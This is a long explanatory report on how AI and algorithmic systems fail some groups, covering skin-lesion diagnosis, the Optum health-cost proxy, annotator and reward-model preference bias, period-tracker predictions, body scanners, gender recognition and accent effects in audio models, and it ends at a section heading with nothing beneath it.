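Models that diagnose skin lesions from photographs also do worse for people with darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools results from many studies, puts the difference in AUROC at 0.07. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A drop from 0.90 to 0.83, for example, means the model ranks seven more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order.

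General-purpose chatbots have shown the same pattern. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2025 study that tested ChatGPT-4o, a model since superseded, on 324 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The model missed more cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and raised more false alarms on darker skin than on lighter skin. The study counted types III to VI on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin tone as darker. Type III is often light brown, so the result may not describe very dark skin well.

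Worse results for dark skin are usually attributed to training sets that contain few images of it. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, a 2021 study, tested this explanation by training one model on 150 images of lighter skin and another on 150 images of darker skin. According to the same review, the light-skin model was still better at telling melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. Neither group had fewer examples, and because the models were separate, the light-skin images could not affect the dark-skin model's settings. The remaining gap could therefore be noise in Chen and colleagues' sense, if photographs of dark skin contain less of the information needed for a diagnosis. It could also be due to chance, because 150 images is very few, or to a difference in quality between the two image sets.

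Doctors' own research cannot yet show how skin type affects diagnosis. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin examination with a magnifying instrument, finds that studies rarely report diagnostic failures separately by skin type. Apparent differences between skin types may come from pigmentation, the mix of lesions, the part of the body or how the picture was taken.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that an algorithm trained mainly on images of East Asian patients performed poorly on White Americans. The clinics and cameras probably differed as well as the skin, but the result suggests that darker skin is not simply harder to diagnose.

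## How do labels and prediction targets favour some groups over others?

A dataset can include every group in the right proportions and still disadvantage some of them if the model learns the wrong answers from it, and adding more examples does not fix this. Those answers depend on which target developers choose, meaning the quantity the model should predict, and on which label someone gives each example. When the quantity that matters is hard to measure, developers often substitute one that is easy to measure, called a proxy target.

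### A health score that measured spending

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm. They obtained its scores for patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured.

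The algorithm computed each score from the previous year's claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

The target was a patient's total medical costs over the year, and by that standard the scores were fair. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both:

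E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

where *R* is the score and *Y* the outcome. With cost as *Y*, this roughly held. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as *Y*, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

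Both results can be true because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose that each condition adds $2,000 to a patient's costs, and that a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same number of conditions. A White patient with four conditions then costs $8,000, and a Black patient with four costs $6,200. Black patients reach $8,000 only at an average of 4.9 conditions. The more accurately a model predicts cost, the more closely it reproduces this difference.

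Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why spending differed. They suggest the difference may reflect lower trust in the health system, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and practical obstacles such as transport and childcare. Black patients had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis but lower costs for surgery and outpatient specialists, which fits a pattern of late or interrupted care.

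Cost was a defensible target. The programme aimed partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the measure would have passed a conventional validity check. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026), Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing", an error that auditors will miss if they take the objective as given.

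### What a different target would change

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many Black patients the score had excluded by simulating a programme without the health gap. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

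Ragnedda and Ruiu present the 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but a retrained model would probably not reach it. The simulation used patients' race and their actual conditions in the year the algorithm was predicting, neither of which the algorithm had. In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on different targets, without using race. The change was smaller but still large.

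| Target | Share of all costs among those selected | Share of all active chronic conditions among those selected | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model selected the patients with the top 3% of its scores. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but found fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money and one that mainly wants to treat the sickest could reasonably disagree about which to predict.

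Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they did little to correct the score's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

### What has happened since

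The algorithm's developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Optum and Obermeyer's team then tried a prediction target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, arguing that hospitals were meant to combine the score with other information, above all doctors' expertise. The enrolment figures from the one hospital in the study do little to support that defence.

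The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group. *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they told the company to prove the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, in Fierce Healthcare, quotes them as calling the results "unlawful in New York". Both articles date from the start of the investigation, and the 84% figure comes from an experiment, so this evidence does not show that hospitals received a corrected product.

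The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) also responded, testing two of its own diagnosis-based models on Medicare data. The firm, which has an obvious interest in the result, reported no sign of racial bias by a similar definition.

Researchers have used the case to study how developers could avoid the problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which risk factors a model should use when its target is distorted. Adding more factors does not always improve the model. For example, distance from a clinic may help predict cost because people who live far away get less treatment, but including it would push their scores below their actual need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets before deployment. Its developers report that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available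 data, was enough to identify the least biased target in this case.

### Who decides what the right answer is

A hospital bill is at least a recorded fact, but labelling a post as offensive requires a judgement. Annotators, the people paid or asked to label data, must make that judgement for every training example. Much research treats their personal opinions as the main danger. For example, Hube and colleagues wrote in 2019 that mitigating workers' biased judgements is "crucial in reducing noisy labels and creating higher quality data".

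Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object that annotators often have little freedom to express an opinion. The client who orders the data typically chooses the categories and writes the instructions, and may clean or relabel the results. Workers they interviewed in Argentina earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour, and a retired woman they interviewed in Venezuela had a monthly pension worth one dollar. Workers on labelling platforms risk a ban if they ignore instructions, so they have a strong incentive to apply categories they think are wrong.

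Miceli and colleagues conclude that the word "bias" obscures the role of power. Managers or clients decide what counts as true, but "bias" implies that the data have a true value and that a careless or prejudiced worker strayed from it. In their example, Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans in 2015 after its algorithm failed to recognise their names as real under its "real name" policy. More Indigenous names in the training data might have prevented this, but would not have settled who decides what a real name is or whether Facebook needs the policy.

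Their article is a commentary that draws on interviews. It does not measure how many labels would change if workers had better pay or more say, and it does not show that annotators' own views are unimportant. Experiments on offensive language suggest that both the annotator and the instructions affect the label.

### African American English labelled as offensive

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues of widely used collections of tweets that annotators had labelled for hate speech. The study found that features of African American English correlated with labels such as "offensive", and that models trained on the tweets reproduced the pattern. Tweets in the dialect, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive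 Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and every classifier tended to flag African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than Standard American English.

A correlation alone doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since the tweets in the two dialects may differ in content. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, and found that annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. Being told the dialect could have made some annotators too lenient, or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Still, the experiment shows that a client can change the labels by changing what annotators see, which supports Miceli and colleagues' point about who controls the task.

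Labels also vary with annotators' attitudes. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study by Sap and colleagues, compared people's toxicity ratings with their identities and beliefs. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic than others did, and African American English as more toxic. For anti-Black language, scores from PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, matched these annotators' ratings better than other annotators' ratings.

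Recruitment can make this worse. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that people who do not speak African American English are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Hiring experts may not help, because earlier work reviewed in the paper suggests that they and crowd workers are prone to similar biases. The paper suggests training annotators better as a remedy.

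Developers can also keep the labels and change how the model learns from them. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) penalised a classifier for relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms on text in that dialect, with little loss of performance on the hate speech data. If the original labels are biased, slightly lower agreement with them may not mean that the classifier is worse.

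### What a majority vote does to a minority

Clients commonly ask several people to label each item and keep the answer that most of them give. Suppose that one annotator in ten belongs to a dialect community and that the client assigns five annotators to each item at random. The community has a majority only if it supplies three, four or five of them, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

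or about 0.9%. On the other 99% of items, its members can be outvoted even if they all agree. Hiring more annotators per item increases the chance that somebody from the community will see it but reduces the community's chance of deciding the label.

| Annotators per item | Chance that at least one is from the community | Chance that the community has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
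| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 79% | 0.003% |

Being outnumbered among annotators does a dialect's speakers no harm if outsiders judge the dialect correctly. Suppose one annotator in ten belongs to the community, and every member recognises a particular post as harmless. If 30% of outsiders find the post offensive, a randomly chosen annotator will mislabel it 27% of the time, and a majority vote of five will mislabel it 13% of the time. If 70% of outsiders find it offensive, those error rates rise to 63% for the single annotator and 73% for the vote. Voting cancels out scattered mistakes but amplifies a misunderstanding that most annotators share. The final label does not show which has happened, because a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote look the same once the client has discarded the individual answers.

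### Whose preferences train language models

Chatbot developers use a similar procedure, in which annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that annotators may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the data record only which response they chose.

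The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. The formula then gives direct answers a score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. That number still contains the split, but a chatbot trained only to get the highest score will give everybody direct answers.

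The mismatch grows with the number of qualities on which people differ. If 60% of users share the majority preference on each of formality, level of detail and style, and these preferences are independent, a chatbot that follows the majority on all three will fully suit only about 22% of users (0.6³ ≈ 0.22).

Real reward models also reflect some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions these models reward with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompts asking for a particular group's perspective did not fully solve the problem.

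Outsiders can investigate whose preferences a model has learned only if the data include information about the annotators. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two datasets with this information, Community and PRISM. Community records users' demographics, education and political stances. PRISM has more details about each user and includes ratings from 1 to 100, so researchers can distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

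### Keeping disagreement or settling on one answer

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train the model on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. If four of five annotators call a post offensive, the model is trained to output 0.8 instead of "yes". The minority's view then affects the score, but if a platform removes every post scoring above 0.5, the result is the same as taking a majority vote.

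*ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among four annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. On a standard test of reward models, this method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer comparisons, so keeping information about disagreement can make training more efficient. But the method records only how many people disagreed, not who they were. If speakers of one dialect always disagree with the majority, the method treats the majority's preference as weaker but doesn't represent theirs as a separate preference.

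Separate predictions for different groups or individuals would avoid this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends personalisation, and cites evidence that models predict minority annotators' preferences poorly even when they predict the majority's well. But separate predictions require enough data from each group or person, and the smallest groups provide the least data.

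There is also a good case for a single label. Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a biopsy found cancer, and disagreement about them is mostly error. Even on matters of judgement, a platform must either remove a post or leave it up. Users can understand and challenge one published standard more easily than a different standard for each reader. Collecting and storing many opinions also costs money.

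Not all disagreement among annotators should influence a model. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators who held racist beliefs saw less harm in anti-Black language than other annotators did. A developer who keeps every annotator's answer must still decide whose judgement should count for which posts. For a harmless joke in African American English, speakers of the dialect are probably better judges than five annotators chosen at random.

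## What happens to people whose bodies or lives do not fit the model?

Better annotators can correct a label only if the right answer is one of the options. Developers choose the options when they formulate the problem, which means deciding the model's inputs, its outputs and what counts as correct. If none of the possible outputs fits someone, more data of the same kind will not help them.

Zhu and colleagues looked for such mismatches in three well-being technologies: the period tracker Clue, an experimental fitness app and the Oura ring. They compared each product's documentation with what it was like to use or build. Much of their evidence is first-hand, and all of them are academics in Western settings who are among the products' intended users. They say their results do not generalise and other cases might produce different findings. Their cases are most useful for explaining how a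 misfit arises, since they cannot be used to estimate how many people it affects.

### Clue and the regular cycle

Zhu and colleagues studied Clue, an app that predicts periods, ovulation and premenstrual symptoms. One of them worked through the app from registration to deletion. When the researcher turned predictions on, a message appeared that began, "If your cycle length varies, you might want to turn off Clue's predictions." It listed groups more likely to have varying cycles, including teenagers, people aged 45 or over, those who were breastfeeding or recently pregnant, and those with conditions such as endometriosis. Clue also recommended hiding irregular cycles from the data to improve the results. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model suits bodies with regular cycles. They expect it to fail also for people on hormone therapy, including trans people whose treatment disrupts their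 cycles.

Irregular menstrual cycles are common. Barncard (2021), in *Window to access legal abortion may close*, describes a study of 1.6 million cycles from 267,209 American adults, in which 22% of people had cycles that differed in length by seven or more days. Only about 1% of cycles matched the textbook pattern of 28 days with ovulation on day 14. The study, *Menstrual irregularity as a biological limit to early pregnancy awareness* (2022), found that irregularity was more common among young women, Hispanic women and women with diabetes or polycystic ovary syndrome.

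The share of people counted as having highly variable cycles depends on the threshold researchers choose. In *Characterizing physiological and symptomatic variation in menstrual cycles using self-tracked mobile-health data*, Li, Urteaga and colleagues (2020) studied 378,694 Clue users aged 21 to 33, an age at which cycles vary relatively little. They counted users as highly variable if consecutive cycles typically differed by more than nine days, and 7.7% met this stricter test. Those users supplied only 3.7% of the recorded cycles, because they had logged an average of six each, compared with 13 for the others. Their longer cycles explain only part of this difference, and some may have stopped using the app.

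### Why a longer record barely helps

Clue's *How are my predictions and averages calculated?* explains that the app bases its predictions on a user's last 12 cycles, but does not give the formula. Suppose a simpler app predicts the next cycle by averaging the last six. For a user whose cycles all last 28 days, it correctly predicts 28. For a user whose last six cycles lasted 24, 38, 29, 45, 26 and 36 days, it predicts 33, although none of the six was within two days of that. If the next cycle lasts 25 days, the prediction is wrong by eight. The median, which the health app Bevel uses, would be 32.5, which is wrong by seven and a half.

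If a user's cycles vary independently around a fixed average with standard deviation σ, a prediction from *n* cycles has a typical error of σ√(1 + 1/*n*). For the irregular user, σ is about eight days.

| Cycles averaged | Typical error if σ = 1 day | Typical error if σ = 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 days | 8.6 days |
| 12 | 1.0 days | 8.3 days |
| Unlimited | 1.0 days | 8.0 days |

Even a lifetime of records would improve the irregular user's predictions by less than a day, and other people's records would not help this method at all. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that adding more people with irregular cycles to the training data might shift the "global averages" to which Clue compares its users, but would leave the idea of a regular cycle in place. An error in the predicted period date can also affect the ovulation estimate, because Clue counts back 13 days from the next predicted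 period, although an ovulation test or temperature readings can influence the result.

The app would help the user with irregular cycles more by telling them to expect a cycle of between 24 and 45 days. If cycle lengths vary randomly, with no trend, the chance that the next one falls within the range of the last six is 5/7, or 71%. This prediction is vague, but the user would at least know to be prepared from day 24. The review *Mobile Apps for Women's Physiology Tracking* recommends showing such ranges because a single date can give an "illusion of precision".

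A better model can also make better use of existing data. When a user forgets to log a period, two cycles of 28 days look like one of 56. *A generative, predictive model for menstrual cycle lengths* (2021) presents a model that allows for such gaps and updates its prediction as the current cycle goes on. On records from 186,108 Clue users, the model predicted cycle length better than simpler methods, especially late in the cycle.

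Adding new body measurements may not be enough to make a model work for people who do not fit it. *Tracking of menstrual cycles and prediction of the fertile window*, a study at a Shanghai hospital, added temperature and heart rate, but for women with irregular cycles the algorithm still detected only 36.3% of menstruation and 21.0% of the fertile window. The study classed women as irregular if their usual cycle was shorter than 25 days or longer than 35, so some of them may have had long but predictable cycles.

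Wrong period predictions can cause distress. In interviews for *Flowing data*, about half of those who discussed accuracy were satisfied with their app's predictions. Others described needless preparation, worry about their health and, in one case, fear of being pregnant. Five had changed apps or gone back to a paper calendar. Another stopped tracking symptoms because her mood and pain seemed to change with the predictions.

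### A fitness app that learns what motivates people

If predictions can influence how people feel, a system that learns from their behaviour may be measuring its own effects. The second case, a fitness app that Jichen Zhu helped to develop, has this problem. Many such apps rank users on a leaderboard to motivate them. Some people try harder when they see more active users, while others are discouraged and do better when they see less active ones. The team wanted to learn each user's preference, so the project began as an attempt to avoid designing for a universal user.

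The app used a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that balances choosing the option that has worked best so far against testing others that might work better. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler choosing between machines with unknown payouts faces the same trade-off. In the fitness app, the options were different groups of people to show the user, some more active and some less. The app recorded which profiles the user chose to look at, the user's daily steps and the user's own rating of their motivation. Once there was strong enough evidence of a preference, the app could show more people of that kind.

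A basic bandit algorithm assumes that each option's average payout stays the same. Suppose an app shows a user less active people on some days, when the user walks 7,000 steps, and more active people on others, when the user walks 6,000. The app then starts showing less active people every day. The user soon gets bored of being far ahead of everyone, and their steps fall to 5,500 a day. If the algorithm weights all past days equally and has ten earlier days at 7,000, the average for this option takes 20 days to fall to 6,000, the average for the other option. With 30 earlier days, it takes 60, because the algorithm responds more slowly when it has more old data. Giving recent days more weight would speed up the response.

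Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether users changed in response to the app. When they describe the project, they say it is unclear whether a preference learned in one environment would last in another. In their discussion, they say the case shows that users' comparison behaviour changes as the app matches them with different people, but they give no measurements of the change. They also chose their bandit method by testing several on simulated users, built from existing Fitbit step records, because comparing them all on people was not feasible. This left open how real people might react to each version. The people most at risk are those whose motivation depends heavily on who they are with, but nothing suggests that they belong to a marginalised group, so on this evidence the app has a modelling problem rather than an algorithmic bias.

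### The Oura ring and being neither well nor ill

The Oura ring records sleep, activity, heart rate and body temperature, and calculates a "readiness" score from 0 to 100. In 2024, a score above about 85 meant the wearer was ready for more challenges, and one below about 70 suggested rest. The score compared the past 14 days with the wearer's two-month trend and gave the last three to five days more weight. The app had only two modes, Normal and Rest.

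One of Zhu's co-authors wore the ring for six months and kept a diary. Between March and August 2024, the wearer had repeated flare-ups of symptoms such as dizziness, tremors, chest pain and mild fever, each lasting five to seven days. A health hotline and a doctor could not explain them, and the ring mostly showed normal health. On 12 June, its illness detection picked up a change in temperature and suggested Rest mode, even though the readiness score was high. The wearer did so for two days, then returned to Normal mode because the score had improved, despite still feeling unwell. Travel caused a milder problem, because the wearer needed time to settle into a new routine after each move and neither mode suited that period.

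Long averages can hide a short illness. If a daily reading is normally 85 but drops to 65 for five days, a simple 14-day average falls only to 78. Oura gives recent days extra weight, which would make the fall larger, but repeated flare-ups would also lower the two-month trend and make the next one look less unusual. Sensors may also miss symptoms such as vertigo. Data from a single wearer with no diagnosis cannot show whether the ring missed an illness or correctly measured someone who felt worse than the readings suggested. Either way, data from thousands of other wearers would not create a mode between Normal and Rest. Zhu and colleagues would "decentre" such assumptions about the normal body, for example by letting wearers choose the time window.

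### A scanner with two buttons

At an airport, being put in the wrong category can lead to a body search. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock describes going through a body scanner in Detroit in June 2017. An officer pressed a button for "Male" or "Female", and the software compared the traveller's body with the shape expected for that category. Costanza-Chock, who is non-binary and transgender, expected an alarm either way, at the chest if the officer chose "Male" or at the groin if the officer chose "Female". This time the screen highlighted the groin. A male officer loudly volunteered to do the search without asking what Costanza-Chock preferred, and a female officer eventually did it in front of a line of passengers.

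Scanning another million men and women would define the two expected shapes more precisely, but this traveller would still fit neither. Costanza-Chock inferred how the software worked from experience, not from the manufacturer's documents, but National Law Review also reports that the algorithms recognised only male and female, and that officers picked one according to how the traveller presented.

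The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, later decided to replace the software. TSA (2022) announced $18.6 million for the update and, in the meantime, introduced less invasive checks for some passengers whose scans set off an alarm in a sensitive area. According to its *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* guidance, the agency planned to install a gender-neutral algorithm nationwide by the end of June 2023 and expected it to halve false alarms. An average across all passengers would not show how much the false alarm rate fell for trans travellers.

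Meanwhile, the rules for the search that follows an alarm have become stricter about sex. In February 2025 TSA barred transgender officers from doing pat-downs, to comply with a presidential order that recognises two unchangeable sexes (WSB-TV, *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs*). A spokesperson told Fox News that only male officers may search male passengers and only female officers female passengers, whatever the officer's gender identity. In *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint ECF 22* (2026), a transgender officer argues that the policy prevents her from doing core parts of her job solely because she is transgender. Her case concerns staff, but the rule also makes no provision for passengers who are neither male nor female, so new software removes the two categories from only one stage of the screening.

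### Software that infers gender from a face

Automatic gender recognition estimates a person's gender from a photograph or video. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 research papers on the technology published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two values, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable and 60.3% treated it as a matter of physical features. The 72.4% figure is the least certain, because Keyes sometimes had to infer the view from hints, such as a list of "biological traits" that put gender next to age and race. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a picture tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", and did not consider that the person might be trans.

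Even a very large test will miss the problem if it uses the same two categories. The US standards agency NIST tested gender classifiers from five companies and a university on close to a million visa photographs and police mugshots. The test could measure how often the software disagreed with the files, but not whether the files were right. Keyes describes another team that checked its software against Twitter users' own descriptions. The team searched only for words such as "husband" and "mom", so it could only identify users as men or women.

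Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, used a wider range of categories. They examined ten commercial image-analysis services, eight of which classified gender, all using only two gender categories. The researchers then collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and ran them through five services. The gender classifiers did consistently worse on trans people than on others and never classified a non-binary person correctly.

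Software that offers only two genders cannot classify non-binary people correctly. Posts tagged #nonbinary, #genderqueer or #agender supplied 1,050 of the photographs, so the software could score at most 57% on the whole collection. In a population where 1% of people are non-binary, the same software could score 99%. Hashtags are an imperfect record of gender, since many posts carried more than one, so the exact count is uncertain, but the software would still have no correct answer for non-binary people.

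Users can't rely on the software's confidence score as a warning either. If the probabilities of "male" and "female" must add up to 1, the higher one is always at least 0.5. One service rated a photograph of a young woman beside a statue as 0.500002 likely to be female. Such a score means that the software rates the two labels as almost equally likely, but no score can mean that neither label applies.

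Some of the same services also had a labelling feature that scored each word separately instead of forcing a choice, so one picture could receive both "boy" and "daughter", or neither. But adding a "non-binary" category would not solve the problem, because a face does not reveal how a person identifies. In Chen and colleagues' terms, that error is noise, which more photographs cannot remove. Scheuerman and colleagues would prefer companies to stop classifying gender and describe visible details such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). A developer who has a good reason to know somebody's gender can usually ask.

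The harm done by misclassifying someone's gender depends on what the classification is used for. Researchers have proposed billboards that advertise cars to men and dresses to women, and bathroom doors that alert an operator when somebody of the "wrong" gender walks in. Keyes warns that such an alert could end in a call to the police, though this is a prediction about a proposed system. Keyes also argues that an error rate that falls mainly on one population is discrimination, and that it cannot be excused by saying that trans people are few and every algorithm makes some mistakes. Trans people, Keyes adds, are already treated as outliers almost everywhere.

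### Disabled people as outliers

Outliers are data points far from the rest, and analysts often delete them because they may be mistakes. Suppose 98% of people take about 10 seconds to log in to a service, while 2% use an assistive device and take about 40. In both groups, individual times have a standard deviation of two seconds. A common rule deletes anything more than three standard deviations above the overall average, here about 25 seconds. The rule removes everyone who uses the device. If they made up 15% of the data, the limit would rise to about 47 seconds and nearly all of them would stay. The rule removes them because they are a small share of the data, so collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not keep them in.

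Keeping disabled people in the data may not be enough. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian researcher in inclusive design, has described testing how models meant to guide driverless cars through intersections would respond to a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. Every model would have driven on and hit her. After the developers trained the models on more examples of people in wheelchairs, they made the same error with greater confidence. A plausible explanation is that most wheelchair users move in the direction they face, so the new examples reinforced the wrong prediction. This is an anecdote about prototypes, without published error rates. A car that slows down whenever it detects something unfamiliar would be safer for Treviranus's friend than one trained on more examples of typical wheelchair users.

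Treviranus's friend is unusual even among wheelchair users, and disabled people differ too much from one another for a single extra batch of data to represent them. Many people are outliers in some respect. If 95% of people are typical on each of 20 independent traits, only about 36% are typical on all of them (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

### When a product is meant for only some people

Designers can reply that no product suits everyone, and that one made for a defined group may serve that group very well if they state whom it is for. Clue's advice to turn predictions off can be read as an example of this openness. Friedmann, in *New in Clue*, introduced the option for people whose cycles vary so much that "regular predictions are no longer useful", and quoted a user whose cycles ranged from 31 to 86 days. For these users, hiding the predicted date is better than showing a useless one. Bevel's *Cycle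 Common Questions* similarly warns that predictions may not be very accurate for highly irregular cycles.

The reply is weaker if Clue promises more in its advertising than its warning supports. Its App Store description offers "advanced, personalized predictions" and addresses people "navigating perimenopause", the years before periods stop. Many of them are over 45, one of the groups to whom the app's own message suggested turning predictions off. If they do, they can still use Clue to keep a record, but they lose the feature most people want from such an app. In a survey reported in *Menstrual Cycle Management and Period Tracker App Use*, 85% of 431 period-tracker users used one to predict their next cycle.

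A warning also helps only people who can act on it. Someone with irregular cycles can switch off predictions, choose another app or use a calendar. An airline passenger can't choose a different scanner, and a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car never consented to its use.

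## Do language and voice models assume a default user?

The two buttons on an airport scanner show that its makers assumed two kinds of passenger. A default user is harder to spot in a general-purpose chatbot, which accepts any text, or a voice model, which accepts any recording. Researchers look for one by repeating the same request and changing a single sign of who is making it, such as an accent, a dialect or a word for race. If the responses differ by more than chance would explain, the sign affected them. This does not show that the model treats one group as the norm, since it could respond differently to every group without favouring any.

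### Accents that models transcribe correctly

Older voice assistants converted speech to text and then answered the text. An accent could affect the answer only through transcription errors, which still occur. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) found that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with speakers' first language, while human listeners' accuracy did not. Newer audio models process the sound directly, so they can also respond to how a person speaks.

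Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, tested whether a speaker's accent changes the quality of a model's advice. They cloned one male-sounding and one female-sounding voice for each of six English accents, and used each voice to ask the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations. Three models (LFM2-Audio-1.5B, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni-30B) gave 2,880 answers. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each answer from 1 to 5 without being given the speaker's identity.

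Accent made no statistically significant difference to these ratings overall. When the judge compared answers in pairs, however, answers to Eastern European speakers won 142 times and lost 192 times (p = 0.007). The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, because the researchers chose to test this accent after it had come last out of six.

Eighteen human raters, who also did not know the accents, found a clearer difference. The researchers used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a score for each accent from the raters' choices. The score was 0.202 for mainstream US English and 0.114 for Eastern European English, so a rater would prefer the answer given to the American 64% of the time (0.202/0.316). The weaker answers were usually polite but short and generic.

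Speech recognition errors do not explain this well. In a separate check, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni got only 6–9% of words wrong for any accent, and both had their lowest error rate, 5.8%, on Eastern European speech. If a model recognises the words correctly but gives a worse answer, something else in the voice is probably affecting the answer. The model would have learned this in training, by associating some ways of speaking with fuller answers than others, so better speech recognition would not remove the effect.

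This reasoning doesn't work for LFM2-Audio, which had the largest difference in ratings, at 0.59 points between Southern British and Eastern European speakers. The spread for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. LFM2-Audio got 57% of Eastern European speakers' words wrong, compared with 15% of Southern British speakers'. These figures are inflated because it sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it, but it may also have misrecognised some words.

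Two voices per accent are also too few to separate the effect of an accent from that of an individual's voice or a flaw in the cloning. The human raters liked the answers to Indian English speakers best (0.249) and scored those to Southern British speakers (0.152) slightly below those to Latin American speakers (0.157), so their ranking does not look like a simple preference for native speakers.

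The clearest sign of a default came from a preliminary test in which the models had to name the speaker's accent. They labelled 171 of 180 recordings "Mainstream US English", although only 30 were of that accent. A model's output may still vary with an accent it cannot name, so a developer can't rule out bias by showing that the model fails to identify accents.

### Evidence for a learned norm

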